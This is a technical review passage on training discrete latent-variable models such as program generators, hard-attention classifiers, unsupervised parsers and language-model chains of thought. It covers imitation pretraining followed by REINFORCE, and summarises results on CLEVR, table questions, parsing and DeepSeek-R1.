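$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(z^*_t\mid x,z^*_1,\dots,z^*_{t-1}).$$

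3. Switch to a policy gradient on a larger set of inputs, which need only a final answer and no example choice.

The imitation loss has a separate term for each step. In the program with four steps and ten options per step, an untrained policy gives the correct option a probability of 0.1 at each step. Training raises the correct option's logit with a gradient of 0.9 at every step, regardless of whether the policy would get the other three right. The gradient of expected reward is this gradient multiplied by the probability of the whole program, so it starts 10,000 times smaller. Imitation also removes the noise from sampling programs.

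Because the accuracies of the separate steps multiply, raising each of four steps from 10% to 50% raises the chance of a fully correct program from 0.0001 to 0.0625, a factor of 625. The share of groups of 16 samples that give no gradient falls from 99.8% to 36%. The policy is still wrong most of the time, but most groups now contain a success that reinforcement learning can use. This may be why a shortened SFT phase on 1% of the inputs was nearly enough in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

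Longer programs need more accurate imitation. With 20 steps, it takes about 80% accuracy per step to get 1% of programs right.

### Labelled programs for questions about images

Some of the clearest early tests used CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders. A typical question is "How many other objects are the same size as the green ball?" Each question comes with the program that generated it, so researchers can choose how many programs to show the policy.

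In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to arrange small neural networks, called modules, into a different layout for each question. To count the objects that are the same size as the green ball, one module might find the ball, the next might move attention to objects of that size, and the last might count them. The layout is the discrete latent variable, and the modules are the downstream network.

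Hu and colleagues used hand-written rules to turn the CLEVR programs into expert layouts. In the first stage, the policy learned to copy these layouts while the modules learned to answer questions with them, so the modules did not have to adapt to random layouts. In the second stage, they dropped the expert layouts and trained the whole system with a policy gradient, a moving-average baseline and a small entropy bonus.

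Without the expert, the system reached 69.0% accuracy. On questions that compare the size, colour, material or shape of two objects, it scored between 49% and 54%, about as well as guessing between yes and no. Cloning the expert gave 78.9%, and reinforcement learning after cloning gave 83.7%. The modules also kept training during reinforcement learning, so better layouts may not explain all of the final 4.8-point gain.

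Imitation mattered less on SHAPES, a much smaller dataset with 244 different questions. Training from scratch reached 96.2% there, and cloning reached 100%.

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, asked how many labelled programs such a system needs. They trained it in three stages:

1. The policy learned to copy a small set of labelled programs.
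2. They froze the policy and trained the modules on all the questions, using the programs that the policy produced.
3. They trained both parts together with REINFORCE, using only the answers.

The second stage protects against co-adaptation, because the policy cannot change while the modules learn what each operation means. With 18,000 labelled programs, the system performed nearly as well as one that had all 700,000. CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, so the policy had seen at most 4% of them and must have learned how to combine operations.

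*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reduced the number of program labels to a few hundred. It replaced the learned modules with ordinary Python functions, which run on a list of the objects in the picture. A separate vision system, trained on 4,000 annotated images, produces that list. Yi and colleagues pretrained the policy on one, two or three programs from each of CLEVR's 90 question families before switching to REINFORCE.

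| System | Labelled programs | Training of the policy | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | None | Policy gradient | 69.0 |
| | 700,000 | Imitation | 78.9 |
| | 700,000 | Imitation, then policy gradient | 83.7 |
| Johnson and colleagues | 9,000 | Imitation, then REINFORCE | 88.6 |
| | 18,000 | Imitation, then REINFORCE | 95.4 |
| | 700,000 | Imitation | 96.9 |
| Yi and colleagues | 90 | Imitation, then REINFORCE | 74.4 |
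| | 180 | Imitation, then REINFORCE | 89.5 |
| | 270 | Imitation, then REINFORCE | 99.8 |

The last three rows show how sensitive REINFORCE is to its starting point, since they differ only by one or two extra examples per family. Fixed functions probably explain much of the difference between Yi and colleagues' system and the earlier ones, because with them a correct program nearly always earns its reward from the start of training. Untrained modules can return a wrong answer even when the program is correct.

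Labelled programs could also partly replace question-answer pairs. Yi and colleagues got the same 99.8% from only 9,000 questions when each question came with both a program and an answer.

MAC, a neural network that produces no explicit program, reached 98.9% on CLEVR without imitation or program labels, although it needed more question-answer pairs than Yi and colleagues' system.

Reinforcement learning helped more when the questions changed. Johnson and colleagues collected questions that people had written about CLEVR pictures. These questions used unfamiliar words and had no labelled programs. Training only the policy on their answers raised accuracy from 54.0% to 66.6%. Yi and colleagues' system reached 67.8% on the same questions after pretraining on 500 CLEVR programs and 67.0% after 18,000, so imitating more than a few hundred CLEVR programs did not improve accuracy on these questions.

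*Enhancing Interpretability and Interactivity in Robot Manipulation* (2022) later applied the same method to robotics. It trains a language parser first on a small set of programs, sampled evenly from all the question templates, and then with REINFORCE, using a reward for correct answers.

In more recent systems, a pretrained language model writes the program. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) describes VisProg, which gives the model a few example programs in its prompt, and ViperGPT, which gives it a library of image functions to call from Python. VLAgent, the system in *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025), also gets its plans from a language model and a few examples. The language models learned to write code by imitating large amounts of text, so they can often produce a working program before any training on the task.

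### Finding the examples by search

If no labelled programs are available, one can search for programs that give the right answer. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) does this for questions about Freebase, a database of 82 million entities and values linked by 23,000 kinds of relation. The policy writes a short Lisp program, and the reward is the overlap (F1) between the program's answer and the labelled answer.

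The interpreter narrows the search by ruling out choices that would cause an error. For example, if the program has just selected Abraham Lincoln, the next relation must be one that Freebase records for Lincoln. This reduces the average number of relations to choose from at each step from 23,000 to fewer than 100. Two steps in a row have at most 10,000 combinations instead of 529 million.

Training alternates between search and imitation:

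1. For each question, a beam search keeps the 100 most probable programs and runs them.
2. The system stores the program with the highest reward so far, preferring shorter programs if there is a tie. It skips questions for which every program has failed.
3. The policy trains for 20 passes on the stored programs with cross-entropy.
4. The search starts again with the improved policy.

A better policy finds better programs, which in turn improve the policy. The process usually converged after five to eight rounds.

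This procedure, which Liang and colleagues call iterative maximum likelihood, has two weaknesses. The stored program may be a spurious success, such as one that answers a question about a person's place of death by looking up their place of birth, when the two are the same. The policy also never trains on failures, so it has trouble distinguishing related options such as parents, siblings and children.

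Liang and colleagues therefore added a REINFORCE stage. It takes the five most probable programs from a beam search and scales their probabilities to sum to 0.9. The best stored program gets the remaining 0.1, so it always influences the gradient. On validation questions, the F1 score was 47.8 for REINFORCE alone, 60.1 for iterative maximum likelihood and 67.2 for the combination.

The REINFORCE stage started from random parameters. Starting from the imitation-trained parameters gave worse results, apparently because the policy got stuck in a local optimum. The benefit here came from the stored examples.

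### A memory of successful programs

Liang, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Augmented Policy Optimization for Program Synthesis and Semantic Parsing*, built the stored programs into the policy gradient. Their method, MAPO, keeps a memory $\mathcal B$ of successful programs for each question. Let $\pi_{\mathcal B}$ be the total probability that the policy gives to the programs in the memory. The expected reward is then

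$$J=\pi_{\mathcal B}\,\mathbb E_{\text{inside}}[R]+(1-\pi_{\mathcal B})\,\mathbb E_{\text{outside}}[R].$$

MAPO can compute the average over programs in the memory exactly if the memory is small. It estimates the average over the other programs by sampling from the policy and discarding any program already in the memory. The gradient stays unbiased, and it is less noisy because sampling now covers only the programs outside the memory.

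This does not make the expected gradient larger. With a 0/1 reward, the stored programs contribute $\nabla\pi_{\mathcal B}=\pi_{\mathcal B}\nabla\log\pi_{\mathcal B}$, which is tiny if the policy gives them all low probability. MAPO therefore replaces the factor $\pi_{\mathcal B}$ with $\max(\pi_{\mathcal B},\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed minimum, and reduces the weight of the other programs to match.

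While $\pi_{\mathcal B}$ is below $\alpha$, the stored programs contribute $\alpha\nabla\log\pi_{\mathcal B}$, which is the gradient of the log-likelihood scaled by a constant. If the memory holds one program with a probability of 0.0001 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the gradient becomes 1,000 times larger. Once $\pi_{\mathcal B}$ exceeds $\alpha$, the method goes back to the ordinary expected reward.

MAPO fills the memory by exploring systematically, recording the sequences it has tried so that it never repeats one. It started with 50,000 programs per question on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables, and 1,000 on WikiSQL, which has simpler questions. The table shows the percentage of development questions answered correctly, averaged over five runs.

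| Method | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | under 10 | under 10 |
| Equal imitation of all stored programs | 36.8 | 70.1 |
| Log-likelihood of the memory | 39.7 | 70.7 |
| MAPO | 42.3 | 72.2 |
| MAPO without systematic exploration | under 10 | under 10 |
| MAPO without the minimum weight | under 10 | under 10 |

The last row helps separate the causes of a cold start. That version had successful programs in its memory and a less noisy gradient than REINFORCE, but it still failed. This fits Lin and Ie's finding that reducing noise does not help when the expected gradient is close to zero.

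Equal imitation did worst of the methods that worked, and Liang and colleagues attribute this to spurious programs. If the memory holds one correct program and several spurious ones, equal imitation gives most of the weight to the spurious ones.

### Starting with short programs

A curriculum starts with easier problems, such as short programs, for which random choices succeed more often. If what the policy learns carries over to longer programs, it succeeds on them often enough to keep learning.

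In their work on Freebase, Liang and colleagues first searched for programs with at most two expressions, using only the function that follows a relation from one entity to another. They then allowed three expressions and added a function that filters a set of entities, but limited the relation-following function to relations that had appeared in successful short programs. This curriculum raised the F1 score of the best programs found from 78.5 to 89.5.

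A curriculum can also replace program labels. The parser in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) learns by REINFORCE from the answers to questions about images. Training starts with questions about single objects, then moves to relations between objects, and then to more complex questions with the vision modules fixed. Finally, all parts train together. The researchers found this order essential.

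### Choosing where to look

An image classifier with hard attention processes only a few patches of an image. The patch locations are discrete latent variables, and the training data do not show which patches matter.

Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, trained such a model on ImageNet photographs. It picks six of 361 possible locations, which gives about 2 quadrillion ordered sequences. Elsayed and colleagues made their own examples, using only the class labels:

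1. They trained a classifier on patches from every location, averaging its outputs over the whole image.
2. They ranked the locations by the classifier's highest output at each one. The policy learned to name the top 12 in order, using cross-entropy.
3. They trained the whole model with REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 if the classification was right after six glimpses. The classifier continued to learn by backpropagation.

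The final policy was more accurate than the ranking it had copied. The highest-ranked patches tend to cluster around one or two features of an object, so each extra glimpse adds little information. After REINFORCE training, the policy spread its glimpses over more varied features.

Elsayed and colleagues compared models with and without the second stage and concluded that the stage was necessary for this level of accuracy. Their best version reached 75.0% accuracy while its classifier processed less than a third of the image, but it used a second, larger classification network and higher-resolution images. It was still less accurate than the best ordinary image classifiers of the time.

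### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Cross-entropy trains the policy to copy every choice in the demonstrations, including the wrong ones. In Hu and colleagues' system, the cloned policy scored only 52.5% on colour comparisons, and reinforcement learning raised this to 82.8%. In one example, the policy had learned to insert a module that removed the background before comparing two objects, a step the hand-written rules had left out.

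A model can also become biased by what its examples leave out. Johnson and colleagues trained one system on short questions only. On long questions, its programs were too short, so it scored 55.3%, below the 64.3% of a network that used no programs. Training it with REINFORCE on both kinds of question, with the modules frozen and no further program labels, raised its accuracy on long questions to 77.8%. A curriculum of short programs may create the same bias toward programs that are too short.

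These repairs were possible because the policy still tried other options. Suppose a policy copies a teacher that always gets the last step of a four-step program wrong. If the policy reaches 99% accuracy on each of the first three steps but 0.1% on the fourth, it will write a correct program about once in 1,000 attempts. A half-trained policy with 50% accuracy on every step will succeed about 64 times as often.

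Even with correct examples, long cross-entropy training concentrates probability on those examples and leaves little for alternatives. This low entropy might explain why Liang and colleagues' Freebase policy got stuck when it started from the imitation-trained parameters, although they did not test this explanation.

Recent work on language models gives some evidence that variety helps. *SED-SFT* (2026) adds a term to SFT that encourages diverse outputs. Compared with ordinary SFT, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was slightly lower before reinforcement learning (42.3% against 43.3%) but slightly higher afterwards (57.2% against 56.0%). In *PriFT* (2026), an imitation method called DFT initially produced a better model than ordinary SFT, but that model gained less from reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) also reports that a high score after SFT does not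 reliably predict a high score after reinforcement learning, since simple or repetitive examples can inflate the score after SFT.

### Forgetting once reinforcement learning starts

During reinforcement learning, a policy can lose skills it learned by imitation before it reaches the situations that require them. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied this in video games in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. A pretrained policy may play the later levels of a game well, but early in reinforcement learning it visits only the first few. Updates from those levels change parameters that the policy also uses in the later levels, so it plays the later levels badly when it reaches them.

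Standard methods for retaining earlier knowledge reduced the problem. In the dungeon game NetHack, they raised the best score for a neural network in one scenario from 5,000 to over 10,000 points. The same problem could arise with programs if a policy at first succeeds only on easy questions and its updates on those questions damage what it had learned about harder ones.

### Supervision before self-play

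One might try to avoid forgetting by reversing the two stages, so that imitation comes last. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, tested this on communication games. A speaker network describes an object or a picture to a listener network, which has to identify it. In supervised training, both networks learn from examples of a target language. In self-play, they train together to win the game, using any code that works.

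Self-play used straight-through Gumbel-softmax instead of REINFORCE, so these experiments are about the order of the stages and not about policy gradients in particular.

Using all the examples before self-play worked better than using some or all of them afterwards. Lowe and colleagues give three reasons:

- **Starting from nothing is hard.** If the speaker's messages are meaningless, the listener does best to ignore them, and the speaker then has no reason to make them meaningful. Examples give both networks a usable code from the start.
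- **Invented codes differ from the target language.** The networks then have to unlearn much of what they discovered.
- **Later supervision can break a working code.** In a small game with ten words for ten types of object, the networks learned a code by self-play and then trained on the correct meanings of only some words. This training corrected those words but left others unchanged, so two words could end up with the same meaning. With supervision first, self-play gave the remaining words separate meanings, because the networks could not win otherwise.

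Lowe and colleagues also tested the third reason by constructing codes with the same structure as the target language but the words shuffled. Even with this ideal form of self-play, a model needed three times as many examples as when supervision came first.

In the harder game, which used photographs and English captions, self-play after a single supervised phase did much worse than schedules that kept returning to supervised training. A round of self-play usually made the networks worse at English, but the next supervised round more than made up for the loss. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly, probably because its language could no longer drift.

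### Keeping an imitation term

Instead of alternating, training can combine both objectives in every update. A common form is

$$J_{\text{mixed}}=\lambda J+(1-\lambda)\sum_{z\in\mathcal B}\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x),$$

where $\mathcal B$ holds labelled examples or successful programs from a search, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

A fixed $\lambda$ already produces a gradual change from imitation to reinforcement learning. If $\mathcal B$ contains the only rewarded program, $z^*$, and the policy gives it probability $p$, then

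$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mixed}}=\big(\lambda p+1-\lambda\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z^*\mid x).$$

With $\lambda=0.9$ and $p=0.0001$, imitation contributes about 1,100 times as much to the gradient as expected reward does. When $p$ reaches 0.9, expected reward contributes about eight times as much as imitation.

However, the imitation term keeps pulling the policy towards any wrong examples throughout training. Liang and colleagues give the example of asking what two times two is. The program 2+2 earns the full reward, and the imitation term would keep reinforcing it even if other questions showed that "times" means multiplication.

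One remedy is to lower the weight of imitation during training. MAPO's minimum weight does this automatically, since it has no effect once the policy gives the stored programs enough probability. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, the minimum was active for almost no questions by the end of training, and the bias disappeared with it.

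## Pretraining a discrete model on the output of a relaxed one

A relaxed neural model can supply the examples for imitation pretraining when nobody has labelled the intermediate steps. The procedure has four stages:

1. Train a fully differentiable model on the final answers by ordinary backpropagation.
2. Run it on each training input and note which option gets the most attention at each step. Attention is a set of weights, adding up to 1, with which a network averages its inputs.
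3. Train the discrete policy to copy those options.
4. Refine the policy on the final answers, with REINFORCE or another method for discrete choices.

Researchers call the differentiable model the *teacher* and the discrete policy the *student*. The teacher's mistakes affect only the student's starting point, whereas the bias of a relaxed gradient distorts every update. If stage 4 uses REINFORCE, it then trains the student on the real reward.

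### A soft version of the table program

Mou and colleagues developed this method for table questions. Their student is the policy that picks an operator and a column at each step. The teacher is a neural network from earlier work by Yin and colleagues (2016), which represents the question and every table cell as vectors. Each step of the teacher works as follows:

1. It scores every column, based on the question, the column's name and a summary of the previous step. A softmax turns the scores into weights $p_j$.
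2. In each row $i$, it averages the cells with those weights, $\mathbf c_i=\sum_j p_j\mathbf c_{ij}$.
3. It combines $\mathbf c_i$ with the question and the earlier results to update a vector for that row.

After the last step, a softmax over all 100 cells picks the answer. Every operation is smooth, so backpropagation can train the whole network from the answers alone.

For the question about the largest host country, the weights should ideally concentrate on Area at the first step and on Duration at the second. But the teacher has no equivalent of `argmax`, because it never selects a row outright. Mou and colleagues tried adding gates that marked each row as selected or not, but the gates were hard to interpret and made the teacher less accurate. They therefore pretrained only the column choices and left the operators random.

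Neural Programmer (Neelakantan et al., 2016) instead relaxes the interpreter by running every operator at each step and averaging the results. Averaging works for numbers but may not suit operations such as matching text.

### How much the column labels help

The copied column choices were up to 70% accurate, compared with 10% for random ones. If this accuracy holds at all four steps, the chance of sampling a correct four-step program rises by a factor of

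$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.1}\right)^4=2{,}401,$$

from $7.7\times10^{-8}$ to about 0.00019, or one in 5,400. If every question needed four steps, one pass through the data would then produce about 46 correct programs, instead of one every 52 passes.

This estimate is optimistic because, for a given average accuracy, the product is largest when all the steps are equally accurate. Accuracies of 100%, 90%, 80% and 10% also average 70%, but they raise the chance of success only 720-fold. The calculation also treats the accuracy of the most likely column as the probability of sampling the right one.

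If random programs still select the right cell about 1% of the time, pretraining would raise the share of correct programs among the rewarded ones from about one in 130,000 to only one in 55. Shorter questions probably helped too. When a question takes two steps, the pretrained model samples a correct program 1.4% of the time, so about 13% of groups of ten samples contain at least one.

### Results on table questions

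Mou and colleagues trained the student to copy the teacher's columns for 40 passes, then trained it using REINFORCE with 10 samples per question. They replaced each choice with a random one 10% of the time. This kept the chance of trying the correct column to at least 1%, even where the teacher gave a wrong column a high probability.

They subtracted the average reward of the 10 samples and then set negative values to zero, so failed programs contributed nothing to the gradient. Apart from the random exploration, this does not change the direction of the expected gradient for a question, but it scales the gradient in proportion to the failure rate, so questions that the policy already answers well get less weight.

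The table gives test accuracy in percent. A program counts as correct only if every operator and column is right.

| Question type | Teacher, answers | REINFORCE alone, answers | Pretrained student, answers | REINFORCE alone, programs | Pretrained student, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectWhere | 96.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Superlative | 98.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
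| WhereSuperlative | 80.4 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 91.0 |
| NestQuery | 60.5 | 52.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Overall | 84.0 | 75.8 | 99.8 | 49.5 | 97.6 |

Nearly all of the gain is on the two harder types, where REINFORCE alone never found a whole correct program. The student also did far better than its teacher on these types, because REINFORCE rewarded only programs that gave the right answer. For about 9% of WhereSuperlative questions, a wrong program still gave the right answer.

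Right after pretraining, the student answered almost nothing correctly, because its operators were still random. Its accuracy rose sharply within a few passes of REINFORCE, while the runs without pretraining stayed on a plateau for about 200 passes or never left it. In theory, a REINFORCE pass takes about ten times as long as a copying pass, so the 40 copying passes should take about as long as four REINFORCE passes, not counting the time needed to train the teacher.

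Each result comes from whichever of three random starts had the best validation accuracy. This leaves out the run in which REINFORCE alone failed completely, so the results probably understate the benefit of pretraining for a typical run.

The data are a bigger limitation, because rules and templates generated all the questions, and during training the system received the number of steps each one needed. Questions written by people vary more in wording, and a teacher trained on them might learn less useful attention.

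The discrete student is also faster. On an ordinary processor, it answered 10,000 test questions in 2.65 seconds, while the teacher took 13.86 seconds.

### From the discrete model back to the soft one

Mou and colleagues then reversed the transfer. They trained the teacher's network on the answers and on the columns in the student's programs, with the loss

$$J=J_{\text{answer}}+\lambda J_{\text{columns}},$$

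where $\lambda=0.5$ worked best of the three values they tried. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 96.5%. Training on the true steps instead had given 96.4%, so the student's programs were as useful as perfect labels.

The soft network therefore already had enough capacity to answer most of the questions, but training on the answers alone did not teach it to do so. In one four-step example, its original attention was right at the last three steps but wrong and more spread out at the first. After the reverse transfer, its attention was nearly perfect at every step.

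REINFORCE alone had also learned the last steps and missed the early ones. Even with backpropagation, the early steps were hard to learn from a final answer, but the teacher's attention was still good enough for the student to start from.

### Copying trees from a language model

*An Imitation Learning Approach to Unsupervised Parsing* (Li, Mou and Keller, 2019) applied the method to sentence parsing. The student is the Gumbel Tree-LSTM, which merges neighbouring items until one is left. It had learned poor trees from random initialisation. The teacher is the parsing-reading-predict network (PRPN) by Shen and colleagues (2018), a language model that learns to predict the next word.

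The PRPN estimates a *syntactic distance* for each word, which is the height in the tree at which the word joins the one before it. In ((the cat) (sat down)), the distance is 1 for "cat", 2 for "sat" and 1 for "down". The network compares the current distance $d_t$ with each earlier distance $d_j$:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\mathrm{hardtanh}\big(\tau(d_t-d_j)\big)+1}{2},\qquad g_i=\prod_{j=i+1}^{t-1}\alpha_j.$$

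Hardtanh limits its input to between −1 and 1, so $\alpha_j$ is 0 if $d_j$ is clearly larger than $d_t$ and 1 if it is clearly smaller. The gate $g_i$ controls attention to word $i$ and closes if any distance between that word and the current one is large. At "down", the gate for "sat" is open, but the large distance at "sat" closes the gates for "the" and "cat". The gates are differentiable, so the network can learn the distances by backpropagation without labelled trees.

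A separate procedure then converts the distances into a tree, mainly by splitting the sentence where the distance is largest. Several merge orders can produce the same tree. For example, a parser could join either "the cat" or "sat down" first. Li and colleagues always merged the pair with the smallest distance first, which gave the student a single sequence to copy.

While the student learned to copy the trees, the downstream network also used them to learn to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This should reduce co-adaptation. Li and colleagues then dropped the copying loss and fine-tuned the whole model on the judgment task with straight-through Gumbel-softmax rather than REINFORCE.

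The table shows the trees' F-scores against the Stanford parser. The last column gives their overlap with a right-branching tree, which a trivial rule can build without using the words.

| Source of trees | With punctuation | Without punctuation | Overlap with right-branching, without punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching rule | 18.5 | 58.5 | – |
| Balanced trees | 22.0 | 39.5 | – |
| Student from random initialisation | 21.9 | 36.4 | 33.8 |
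| Teacher (PRPN) | 51.6 | 46.0 | 51.2 |
| Student after copying | 52.0 | 45.9 | 62.2 |
| Student after refinement | 53.7 | 53.3 | 64.9 |

With punctuation, copying accounts for 30.1 of the 31.8 points that the student gained over random initialisation, and refinement for only 1.7.

### What the right-branching baseline changes

Without punctuation, the refined parser scores 5.2 points below the right-branching rule. Li and colleagues explain that the rule does much better on text without punctuation because a right-branching tree wrongly attaches the full stop at the very bottom, when it belongs near the top.

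The result without punctuation therefore doesn't show that the parser learned more about English syntax than a one-line rule contains, but it does suggest that refinement helped. After copying, the student's F-score matched the teacher's, although its trees overlapped more with right-branching ones. Refinement then raised the F-score by 7.4 points and the overlap with right-branching trees by only 2.7.

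The procedure that converts distances to trees has its own bias. After each split, it separates the first word of the right-hand part from the rest, whatever the distances are. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) shows that it therefore cannot build some trees. For instance, after splitting "some trees grow branches leftwards" before "grow", it can't join "grow" and "branches". In the same paper, trees obtained with this procedure from an ordinary recurrent language model had an F-score of 60.1 on short English sentences. The score fell to 46.3 with a version of the procedure that favours left-branching trees.

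Some of what the student copied may thus have come from the hand-written procedure rather than the teacher's training. A fully right-branching tree scores only 18.5 with punctuation, so full right-branching can't explain the teacher's 51.6, but a preference for right-branching within smaller phrases may still have helped.

The advantage of right-branching also depends on the language. *Cascading and Direct Approaches to Unsupervised Constituency Parsing on Spoken Sentences* (2023) reports that right-branching trees score 57.1 on English but 7.6 on Korean.

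Better trees did not improve accuracy on the sentence task, which was 69.9% from random initialisation and 69.2% with copying and refinement. Li and colleagues suggest that many kinds of tree solve the task about equally well, and that training settles on whichever kind is near its starting point. A good start would then lead to grammatical trees even though the task does not require them.

Li and colleagues also used the F-score to decide when to stop training. The final score could therefore come from a temporary peak.

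### Chunking, and a structure that does not last

In their 2023 chapter, Liu and colleagues present the table and parsing systems as two cases of one framework, in which relaxation or pretraining gives reinforcement learning a useful starting point.

Whether a model needs such pretraining depends on the number of possible choices. Jumper reads a text sentence by sentence and can commit to a class only once. With ten sentences and two classes, it has only 21 possible outcomes, and random choices give the right class about half the time. Jumper learns from the class labels through reinforcement learning.

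The chapter also proposes applying the framework to *chunking*, which divides a sentence into short phrases without building a tree. *Unsupervised Chunking as Syntactic Structure Induction with a Knowledge-Transfer Approach* (2021) had already trained a chunker on labels from an unsupervised parser. *The Emergence of Chunking Structures with Hierarchical RNN* (Wu, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) added a step that refines the chunker on a final task.

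Their teacher is a probabilistic grammar that learns from plain text. It averages over possible trees by dynamic programming, so it needs no relaxation. They use the largest left-branching pieces of each tree as chunks. For example, the tree ((the cat) (ate ((deeply fried) fish))) gives "the cat", "ate" and "deeply fried fish".

The student is a recurrent network with a gate that controls whether a new chunk starts at each word. The gate's value stays between 0 and 1, so ordinary backpropagation can train it. An extra loss pushes the value towards 0 or 1, but the student is still only approximately discrete.

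On the CoNLL-2000 benchmark, the teacher's chunks had an F-score of 62.9. The student, which used a pretrained language model, reached 68.6 after learning to copy them and 70.8 after refinement on a summarisation task. A student without the language model reached 65.0 by copying, so most of the improvement over the teacher before refinement came from adding the language model.

A student can do better than its teacher when the teacher's errors are random, because random errors partly cancel out, whereas systematic ones don't. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the correct labels at random and trained the same network on them, its F-score fell only from 96.7 to 91.5.

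Refinement improved the chunks only with both pretraining and the extra loss on the gate, and only for the first few thousand updates. After that, the chunks got worse while the summaries kept improving. Eventually, the model treated almost every word as its own chunk. The student also learned summarisation slightly more slowly with the pretrained gate than with a randomly initialised one.

Adding the copying loss to the refinement stage largely prevented the decline. Wu and colleagues left this loss out of their main method and used labelled validation data, as in much earlier work on unsupervised parsing.

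Given this decline, the parsing results could plausibly be a temporary peak too. On table questions, by contrast, a wrong program usually gives a wrong answer, so training on the answers keeps the program correct. When a model can solve the final task just as well without the intended structure, pretraining can start the model with that structure but doesn't stop it from losing the structure in later training.

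### When attention corresponds to discrete steps

Mou and colleagues leave open the question of when neural networks behave like symbolic programs. Liu and colleagues doubt that attention explains a network's answer, arguing that ordinary attention shows correlation at best. A network that gives 70% of its attention to the Area column still receives information from the other nine columns, and its answer may depend on them.

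For pretraining, though, attention only has to point to the right option more often than chance. It helps if the teacher chooses among the same options in the same order as the student. The table teacher met this condition for columns but not for operators, and the PRPN needed an outside procedure to turn distances into trees.

Even a good soft model can produce a bad discrete one if we take the most probable option separately at each step. Suppose a teacher's attention reflects three correct two-step programs:

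| Program | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, then C | 0.4 |
| B, then D | 0.3 |
| B, then E | 0.3 |

B has the most weight at the first step (0.6), and C has the most at the second (0.4). Copying the choice with the most weight at each step therefore gives B followed by C, which is not one of the three. If the student copied the full weights and sampled each step separately, 52% of its programs would be correct. Mou and colleagues suggested copying the full weights but did not test it.

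*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) examines the same problem in networks that learn which logic gate to use at each node. During training, each node uses a weighted mixture of gates, which makes the network soft. The finished network normally keeps only the most probable gate at each node. The paper separates three sources of error: imperfect training of the soft network, the difference between the best soft and best discrete networks, and the conversion from soft to discrete. Even if the conversion loses no accuracy, keeping the most probable gates may not give the best discrete network.

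The conversion loss varies. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a minimal loss on MNIST and similar datasets. On CIFAR-10, *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) reduced the loss by making the layers discrete one after another during training, so that the remaining soft layers could adjust. Making every layer discrete did not give the best final accuracy, probably because the network then had too little left to adjust.

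One can also test whether the selected options matter. Elsayed and colleagues trained an image classifier to choose where to look by copying a ranking from a soft model. They then covered the patches it selected and gave the images to a separate classifier, whose accuracy fell more than when they covered patches chosen by other methods. They tested the refined policy, but the same check could show whether a teacher's choices are worth copying.

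### Starting soft without a separate student

Some recent methods start with a relaxation but keep the same network throughout. *Forward-Learned Discrete Diffusion* (2026) trains a model to generate discrete data by removing noise, and also learns how to add the noise. Training begins with a continuous relaxation, although REINFORCE would give an unbiased gradient for the noising process.

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models that reason with mixtures of tokens instead of single tokens. The models did best when they were trained with mixtures and then run with ordinary discrete tokens. No second model has to copy the first, but the soft and discrete versions must share an architecture, unlike in the table and parsing systems.

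## Chain of thought in language models as a discrete latent variable

When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning plays the same role as the hidden program in the table questions. Each training example contains a question $x$ and its final answer, but no label for the reasoning $z$. The model samples $z$ one token at a time, then samples an answer that depends on both $x$ and $z$. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. One network samples both the reasoning and the answer, so the policy and the downstream network share all their parameters.

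An untrained network that picked tokens at random would almost never write a correct solution. A pretrained model was trained on many worked solutions and can predict most of the tokens in a new one. If it typically gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.9, it writes that exact solution about once in 38,000 attempts. Every other wording that leads to the right answer also counts towards the initial success probability, $p_0$, so $p_0$ can be far higher than that.

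### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

In 2025, DeepSeek showed that $p_0$ can be high enough for reinforcement learning to start without SFT. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained base model, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the output had the required format, not on the content of the reasoning.

On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 15.6% at the start of training. At that rate, if every problem were equally hard, only about 7% of groups of 16 answers would contain no correct answer. Accuracy rose to 77.9% during training, and the reasoning grew much longer and began to include checks of earlier steps. But the text was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

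DeepSeek-R1's training adds supervised fine-tuning to fix these problems. The table shows the model's scores after each stage. IF-Eval measures how well it follows explicit instructions.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1, stage 1: SFT on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| R1, stage 2: reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 |
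| R1, stage 3: SFT of the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, stage 4: reinforcement learning on all kinds of task | 79.8 | 83.3 |

Stage 2 also rewarded the model for keeping to one language. Most of the stage 3 examples were reasoning written by the stage 2 model and filtered for correctness and readability.

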